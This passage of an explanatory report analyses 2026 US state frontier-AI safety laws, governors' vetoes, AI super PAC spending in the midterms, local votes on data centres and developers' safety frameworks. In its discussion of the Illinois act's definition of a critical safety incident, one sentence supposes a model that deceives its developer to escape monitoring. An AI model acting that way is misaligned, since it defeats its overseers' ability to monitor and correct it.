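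The sponsors did keep some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can issue rules, so it could make some duties more specific without another legislative vote. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

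### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress and the president had failed to act because many were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

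The act follows California's in most respects but restores the compulsory audit. Each year, a large developer must pay an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

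| Law | Who bears the main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | 15 days | No | $1 million | January 2026 |
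| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

*All four use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count.*

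Connecticut enacted a much smaller set of duties in 2026. Its SB 5 mostly concerns other uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and hiring tools, but it protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must set up an internal channel for such reports by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that two broader bills failed before this one passed. Governor Ned Lamont had opposed earlier attempts to regulate AI, the legal news site LexBlog notes, but he signed SB 5.

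IAPP reported during the 2026 session that legislators had also introduced frontier-model bills in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Republicans dominate the legislatures in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and a Republican, Sarah Lightner, sponsored Michigan's bill. Her bill would require outside audits, but CSIS didn't consider it close to passing.

In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight of this kind.

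### How much the laws demand

These laws mainly require companies to keep promises that they write themselves. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act doesn't set the threshold for danger, so a company could choose a very high one and comply by sticking to it. The company can also lower its standards later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

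A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising more increases its legal risk. A careful lawyer may therefore advise keeping the framework vague. The audit only partly guards against this, because it tests whether the company followed the act, not whether its models are safe.

Disclosure is still a reasonable place to start. AEI argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Published plans let outside researchers compare companies' promises, and the Illinois act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Many of the duties also resemble commitments that 20 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A company can quietly abandon a voluntary commitment, but in these states it now has to publish a plan and may have to pay a penalty for ignoring it.

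The Illinois act defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. If foreign spies copied a frontier model from a company's servers, the theft would count only if it led to death or injury. A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring would count without any injury, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Regulators will therefore hear about few near misses unless companies report them voluntarily.

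The act's whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The switch from training costs to revenue also matters. A start-up might raise $2 billion and spend $300 million of it training a model before selling anything. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied to it in full. In Illinois it would have to publish basic information about the model and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. The Illinois act's main fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The highest fine equals 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above that line, and would be trivial for the leading developers.

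### What moved the legislators?

The margins were too wide to show much about legislators' motives, as in the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote. SB 53 passed the California Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 of the Assembly's 80 members in favour, including at least two Republicans. The Illinois House vote was unanimous.

Public opinion made these votes politically safe, but it probably didn't put the bills on the agenda. During the fight over SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute published polls showing that Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, published a poll showing that they didn't, using a question that stressed the burden on business. Legislators could have cited a poll to support either position. Few voters were likely to choose a candidate based on rules about incident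 reports.

Advocacy groups had a more direct role. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps to draft the text and find votes. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode began as a youth group concerned with AI, and the Secure AI Project works on laws to address severe AI risks. These groups gave legislators a reason to spend time on a subject that few voters follow, which is much of what an electoral threat is supposed to do.

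Expert advice influenced the content of these laws more than the decision to pass them. Wiener could revive his effort in the terms of the working group's report, which the governor had commissioned. Companies also supplied expertise. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework in 2025, while legislators were debating these bills, and CSIS notes that the framework was explicitly intended to inform them. Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts this kind of influence over technical rules. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the proposals that became law mirrored industry practice.

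Personal ambition may have helped too, since Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026. But Wiener had taken up frontier models by early 2024, when working on the subject meant making powerful enemies and was not an obvious way to win votes. A politician who only wanted popularity would have done better with a bill on children's chatbots. Conviction explains the sponsors' persistence at least as well as ambition does, though the work could plausibly earn them a national reputation.

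Researchers know little about what state legislators think of AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) analysed reports by state committees instead of interviewing officials, partly because officials are hard to recruit, and it acknowledges that their personal views remain unknown. The closest available evidence is from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI. Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats, but by the second survey a majority of them also supported it.

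Local officials don't write frontier-model laws, and both surveys came before all the votes described here. Still, the surveys suggest that the bipartisan majorities in Illinois and elsewhere reflected some real agreement, though they can't show how far that agreement would hold as proposals became more detailed.

### Why governors had the last word

The industry got its biggest concessions from governors. Opponents of a bill in the California legislature must win over dozens of members to defeat it, many of whom see a vote for safety as an easy one, but they need to persuade only the governor to get a veto. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but it hasn't done so in more than four decades. SB 53's recorded majorities exceeded two-thirds, but nobody would have counted on them to hold if the governor had vetoed the bill.

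This arrangement also suits legislators. Mayhew's point about position taking applies here, because a member can vote for a strict bill, take the credit and leave the governor to disappoint either the public or the companies. Some of the support for SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act may have come from members who expected someone else to soften the bill.

A veto also influences the next bill. Wiener designed SB 53 after seeing what Newsom had rejected, and the bill no longer included audits by the time it reached him. This was an anticipated reaction to the governor and the companies he listened to, and voters influenced it only indirectly.

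Newsom also defended his veto on grounds unrelated to lobbying, arguing that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That's a fair criticism, but it can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and accepted SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and further limits its main duties to companies with large revenues. SB 53's lighter duties explain the difference better, perhaps together with the rapid improvement in models described in his experts' report.

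Newsom said in October 2025 that he would seriously consider running for president after the 2026 midterms, and commentators have used his ambitions to explain both the veto and the signature. He could have vetoed the one bill to please donors, many of them in Silicon Valley, and signed the other to please Democratic primary voters, most of whom want more regulation. Because his ambitions could have explained either outcome, they don't tell us much about why he made these decisions.

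Presidential ambition does not predict how lenient or strict a governor will be. Hochul, who was running for re-election and not for president, demanded nearly the same reductions as Newsom. Pritzker, who is also often mentioned as a possible presidential candidate, signed the strictest of the three laws as the legislature had passed it. Newsom had enough reason to be cautious as governor of California, because the state's budget depends heavily on taxes from people who grow rich in technology. His ambitions show more clearly in how he presented the law. In his signing statement, he described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

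Pritzker also had an easier decision because, by July 2026, two large states had adopted the basic rules and most of the leading developers already had to follow California's. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, now endorsed the shared state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company may have come to see the rules as tolerable, or may have preferred them to whatever legislators might write next. Either way, Illinois passed its audit requirement when the industry no longer opposed such rules altogether.

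### When one state's law works everywhere

One state's law can change what a developer does nationwide, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country. Training a separate version for one state would be impractical, and people in any state can read a safety framework on the developer's website. Scholars of regulation call this spread of stricter rules the California effect, after the state's car-emission rules, which pushed manufacturers to build cleaner cars for other markets too.

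Moving its headquarters to another state would do little to exempt a developer from these laws. New York's act, for example, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it covers a Texas company that serves New Yorkers. To avoid the act, that company would have to give up millions of customers in New York.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a single national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "a de facto national compliance standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The first description seems closer for these three laws, because their definitions are almost identical and a company can usually satisfy all three by meeting the strictest rule on each point. For example, a company that reports an incident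 within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and people in every other state can read an audit it publishes for Illinois.

The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat one place differently. It can switch off a chatbot feature for users in one state far more easily than it can retrain a model, or it can withhold a product altogether. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, because it considered the rules unclear. A small state that imposed expensive duties would be easier to abandon than the EU.

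Enforcement against foreign developers is another gap. A Chinese company may have enough revenue and computing power to meet the definitions. But if it has no American office and posts its model online for anyone to download, the Illinois attorney general will struggle to collect a fine, and American customers could go on using the model.

Courts could also limit how far a state's laws reach beyond its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs affected. The ruling helps states that regulate products sold within their borders. A developer might still argue that a rule about how it trains or uses a model in another state reaches further than a rule about pork sold in California. Congress could also override all three laws, as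 it has repeatedly considered doing.

If federal rules are at least as strict on incident reports and audits, and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, Illinois can designate them and let developers comply with them instead of the state's own rules. The Illinois act also makes regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago can't add their own rules.

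The national reach of state laws also raises a democratic objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He has a point about accountability. A voter in Ohio may want frontier models tested and benefit from an Illinois audit, or she may think the rules are costing the country its lead over China. Either way, she can't vote for or against the Illinois legislators who passed the rules. She can vote for members of Congress who will replace the state laws or leave them alone.

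## What did the 2026 elections show about AI and voters?

Voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could in November 2026, and AI super PACs lost most of the close general-election races they entered. These results do not show that the public has started voting on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in a year when voters were angry about prices, corruption and a war, and most Republicans in close races would probably have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements.

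### Two networks and a borrowed strategy

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company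 Palantir, was another of the biggest donors.

Public First, which supports tighter rules, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money went on elections, so the company's gift doesn't belong in a total of campaign spending. Even so, using Anthropic's money for lobbying and staff may leave the nonprofit with more of its other donations to spend on campaigns.

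Both networks followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry had used two years earlier. Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC, built a huge fund for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who wanted stricter crypto rules, and spent on behalf of allies, or possible allies, in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Whether or not the claim was true, it could frighten other senators, as the gun lobby's similar claim did after Joseph Tydings lost his seat in 1970.

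Fairshake also spread small sums across races that its candidates were certain to win, which earns some goodwill and produces an impressive record. In 2026 the candidates it backed won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore nearly useless as a measure of its power, and the same caution applies to the AI networks' records.

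### An expensive primary in Manhattan

The biggest fight between the two networks was over New York's 12th District, a House seat in Manhattan so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary can expect to go to Congress. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's account.

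Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim that it had made an example of the man behind one of the country's first frontier-model laws. State legislators considering a similar bill now knew that sponsoring it might attract an $8 million campaign against them if they later ran for Congress. Public First could reply that, despite the industry's spending, the district had still elected a representative who wanted AI safety rules.

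Both claims have obvious weaknesses. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one, but its candidate lost. Leading the Future can't show that its advertisements caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher might have won without them. If the defeat was meant to frighten other legislators, there is little sign that it did. Governor Pritzker signed the strictest of the three state laws within weeks, and by December the main frontier bills in Congress had become tougher.

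The primary is also very weak evidence about voters' views on AI safety. The two leading candidates both favoured it, so a Democrat who cared about nothing else could have voted for either of them. A useful test would have needed a serious candidate who campaigned against regulation. Neither of the top two did so, which suggests that neither expected to win votes by opposing AI safety rules, at least among Manhattan Democrats.

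### Adding up the money

Several totals for election spending were circulating by November, and they measure different things. The largest, $250 million, combines crypto and AI. White, who tracks both industries' election spending, puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Stan's figure, taken from White's tracker, is consistent with that, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

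| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs, primaries and general election | White |
| $170 million | Crypto super PACs only | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, across 68 seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

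Subtracting the last two amounts from the $79 million leaves about $18 million. Public First's general-election spending and several smaller AI groups probably account for most of it. These totals are probably all incomplete, because groups don't have to report advertising to the election authorities if it promotes AI without mentioning a candidate. Ruddock notes that Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent heavily in Ohio.

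The figures for the Bores race also differ slightly. Stan's two amounts add up to about $23 million, while Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Neither explains the gap, but they may have used different dates or included different affiliated committees. Even by Sledge's lower figure, this one House primary accounted for 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

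Combining crypto and AI spending can be very misleading about where the AI money went, because the AI networks were far more cautious about competitive races. White's election-night count in *Election results* shows that $92.4 million of the two industries' $112 million in general-election spending went to competitive races, meaning those that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as only leaning to one party. Most of that was crypto money, including the bulk of the $64 million that the crypto industry spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

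### The industry steps back

In the primaries, the AI networks spent mostly on competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats and finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, donors retreated because they expected their support to hurt the candidates they liked, which is an example of anticipated reaction.

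The AI donors' caution may have less dramatic explanations. A member of Congress in a safe seat will probably be there for years, and winning that member's goodwill costs little. Attacking Democrats in close races was also risky when Democrats looked likely to control the House. But the crypto industry faced the same risk and had the same model, and it spent $58.6 million on Republicans who lost three competitive general elections. So the prospect of a Democratic House can't fully explain the AI donors' caution. They may also have simply been prudent after the expensive mess in New York.

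Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark deserves some weight because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors. But it was easy to say once AI companies had become unpopular, and Altman said it before most people had voted.

Leading the Future made one large exception to its caution. According to Stan, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put AI spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including money spent during her primary runoff. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

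That looks less like a clear defeat for the industry when compared with the other close races in which AI groups spent money. White lists nine of these among the competitive races that news organisations had called by the next morning.

| Race | Who the AI money helped | Amount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican (Leading the Future) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Democrat |
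| Michigan, Senate | Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Just over $1 million | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | $810,000 | Democrat |
| Iowa, Senate | Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | $171,000 | Democrat |
| Kansas, Senate | Republican (Alliance for a Better Future and possibly others) | $81,000 | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Republican, in the primary (Public First) | $960,000 | Democrat |
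| North Carolina, 1st District | Republican, in the primary (Leading the Future); Democrat, in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | $509,000; $612,000 | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Democrat (Public First) | $600,000 | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Republican, in the primary (Public First) | $263,000 | Republican |

*Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance wants stronger regulation of AI.*

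Democrats ran in eight of these races and won all of them. In Nebraska, the Republican faced an independent. Public First, which wants strict rules, and Leading the Future, which wants light ones, both lost when they backed a Republican against a Democrat. Stan cites a wider tally by Fortune in which most Republicans with support from either side lost. A candidate's party therefore predicts these results very well, and the donors' AI policy goals add almost nothing to the prediction.

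Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry did get little for its money, but that seems to have happened because voters threw out Republicans, including several whom Public First had helped.

### Data centres lose 40 times out of 41

Some voters could vote directly on data centres. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local measures about data centres on November 3. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped a data centre get built. This split rules out the explanation that people tend to vote yes, or tend to vote no, on any local measure they don't understand.

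*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives a slightly different count for election day, with 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) happens to give the same two numbers for the whole year up to mid-November. The election-day counts probably differ because they define a data centre measure differently. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes general rules on voter approval if they were intended to stop a data centre. In every count, nearly all the measures went against data centres.

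Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven. The others were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Some measures proposed an outright ban. Several Ohio cities banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, far less than the largest AI sites need. A Wisconsin community decided to require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

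Lundry's breakdown shows how much the type of question mattered.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote against data centres | What the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory question | 10 | 81% | Nothing |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% | That project |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% | All future projects in the area |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% | Projects until the pause ends |
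| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% | Large projects |
| General rule on zoning or approval | 5 | 51% | The procedure for approving projects |
| Bond that a developer must post before seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% | Developers who want the tax break |

Voters were most hostile to data centres when they could picture the building. Votes were close when the measure concerned a procedure and didn't mention data centres. The industry's one victory also concerned a procedure. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They may have been voting against red tape, so the result is weak evidence of enthusiasm for data centres.

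About a fifth of the measures were advisory, so local officials could ignore them. Even a binding vote can have little practical effect. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings covering about 546 acres, but the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. A town's ban also applies only within its borders, and a company may find a nearby county that wants the tax revenue.

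But many of the measures do have force. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to throw out the village's agreement with a developer for two data centres and a gas plant. These votes also gave residents a way around their own representatives, because a governor can't veto a town's vote. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide pause on data centres. MultiState notes that opponents across the country then turned to ballot measures, and seven pauses passed in Maine in November. People who want frontier developers regulated have lacked a way around officials such as Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047.

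Only about 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, an average of roughly 5,500 on each. The total is well under 1 per cent of the turnout in a national midterm. The voters weren't a random sample either, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney, and so came from places where opponents had already organised. This matters little to the overall picture, because exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 per cent of voters nationally opposed having a data centre in their community, close to the 73 per cent in the local votes.

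### What people have against data centres

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44 per cent supported building them and 42 per cent opposed it. The exit polls a year later asked about the voter's own community, which produces a more hostile answer, so the real shift was smaller than the difference between the polls. Lundry reports, for example, that New Jersey voters in a Stockton University poll split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town.

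The price of electricity is the most common complaint about data centres in some surveys. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres. Higher bills came first at 23 per cent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15 per cent each, and water use at 13 per cent. In a University of Houston poll, 76 per cent of Texas voters expected a new data centre nearby to raise their electric bill.

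Other pollsters rank the complaints differently. Half of Gallup's respondents mentioned environmental concerns, mainly about water, power and other resources, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people's support depended most on whether they thought the project would make their community a better or worse place to live, which includes noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and how the place looks. A resident might reasonably put any of these under "environment" or "quality of life", so the surveys conflict less than they appear to.

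Concern about AI itself plays some part, though it's difficult to say how much. In TrueDot's survey, only about one person in seven gave harms from AI as the main worry. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard vaguer concerns in focus groups. People called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether technology companies would use them for surveillance. When he pointed out that data centres run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, people told him those already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed.

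Mills reports that at the same Newsweek event, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that wider fears about AI affect how people see data centres. That seems plausible, since a town that expected AI to make everyone richer might put up with more noise. But a vote against a data centre is poor evidence that someone wants companies to test their models or report incidents to the state, and none of the measures that reporters have described dealt with anything like that.

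### Did AI move votes for Congress?

Some commentators thought opposition to data centres had helped Democrats win the 2026 midterms. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presented the Democratic landslide as a revolt against data centres, and The Conversation published an article titled *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026). Surveys of people who had voted, or were about to, can support almost any view of the matter.

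| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, other half | The same, after first asking whether they had any influence at all | 33% |
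| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove the vote | 1% |

TrueDot's experiment explains much of the spread. TrueDot randomly split its sample and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them. It first gave the other half the option of saying that the positions had no influence. That change alone cut the share who reported an influence from 57 per cent to 33 per cent. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to want a low number, but its sponsorship can't explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample.

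NBC's question has the same weakness as the version that produced 57 per cent, because respondents tended to rate every issue highly. Ninety per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89 per cent for the cost of living, 74 per cent for the war in Iran and 73 per cent for immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came well behind. The AP Voter Poll, which PBS News says surveyed about 80,000 voters across every state, agrees with NBC's poll if we count only people who picked the strongest answer. In NBC's poll, 23 per cent said "crucial".

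Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the best case for taking data centres seriously as an election issue. An NBC poll in October found that only 3 per cent of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, but nobody would have given that answer two years earlier. A voter who is furious about a power bill may also tell a pollster that the cost of living is the main problem, while blaming a nearby data centre for the bill. The article is right that these categories overlap, but by the same logic, the voter would have been angry about the bill without any interest in AI.

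CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but this could happen even if the issue changed nobody's vote. In the CBS exit poll, 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If an electorate had equal numbers of each, and all of them voted for their own party as they always had, Democrats would win 58 per cent of the votes of people who opposed data centres and only about 25 per cent of everyone else's.

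More tellingly, most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican, so party loyalty outweighed their dislike. An exit poll by Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But a party can have a big advantage on an issue without gaining many votes from it, as both parties have found on other issues.

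Republicans had many other reasons to lose. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose own finances had worsened, voted for Democrats. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) thinks data centres did matter, but he also lists high prices, the war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. He writes that a Democratic victory was predictable from these factors, though perhaps not one that reached Texas, South Carolina and Iowa.

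### Looking for a comparison

The best way to isolate the effect would be to compare similar places with and without a proposed data centre, and see whether Republicans lost more ground in those with one. The published arguments mostly rely on single cases. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) cites New Jersey's 2nd District, where a Democrat won unexpectedly after a fight over data centres. But Democrats won unexpectedly in many places that year, and the result in a district chosen because it was surprising doesn't show what would have happened without the data centre.

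Candidate races offer a slightly better comparison. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points.

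However, Reason cites an analysis showing that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The article suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, leaving Democrats with less to attack. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse with any advertisement. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that data centres were a winning issue by themselves. Before the election, campaign staff in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing badly.

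Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Two cases don't prove anything, but they fit the Senate results, where party explained the outcome and candidates' positions on AI explained little more.

Their change of position is better evidence of electoral pressure than the results are. Both men had many reasons to welcome the investment, and both moved toward what local voters wanted before anyone had voted. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser at the Newsweek event, interpreted the change the same way, though he said he hadn't seen their private polls. Nothing similar seems to have happened on frontier models, where candidates had no angry residents to answer to and no physical site to campaign at.

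The winners have made promises about data centres that voters can check. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, have both called for a statewide pause on building them, Ruddock reports. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on halting new approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions. Cygnal's survey suggests that they could go further. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, even though only 1 per cent had said that AI drove their vote.

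## Has political pressure changed what developers do?

So far, political pressure has delayed some data centres, added some costs and turned a few voluntary disclosure practices into legal requirements. It does not seem to have slowed work on frontier models, which sped up over the same period.

Political pressure could affect what developers disclose, when they release models or open data centres, what they pay, and the speed or direction of their research. Identifying an effect in any of these areas means comparing what a company did with what it would have done if voters had shown no interest in AI.

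### More paperwork, much of it familiar

The leading developers published safety frameworks well before any American law required them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and said that the law formalised practices it already followed.

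Without a law, though, companies could skip a safety report when it was inconvenient. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, weeks before it published the model card summarising its safety tests. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, which it said wasn't a frontier model, and Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. Since January 2026, a large developer that releases a new frontier model without a report has risked a fine under California law. The law probably matters most for companies that would otherwise be careless.

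Even that effect is hard to attribute to American political pressure alone. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a code of practice that commits them to writing safety frameworks. A company that already has to write a framework for EU regulators gives up little by publishing a version for California.

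SB 53 has given critics legal grounds to object when a company doesn't follow its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A year earlier, the accusation would have had no legal force. But the dispute was about how to interpret the framework, which OpenAI wrote and can change.

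Outsiders can't yet tell whether the rules on reporting incidents work. California keeps the reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027.

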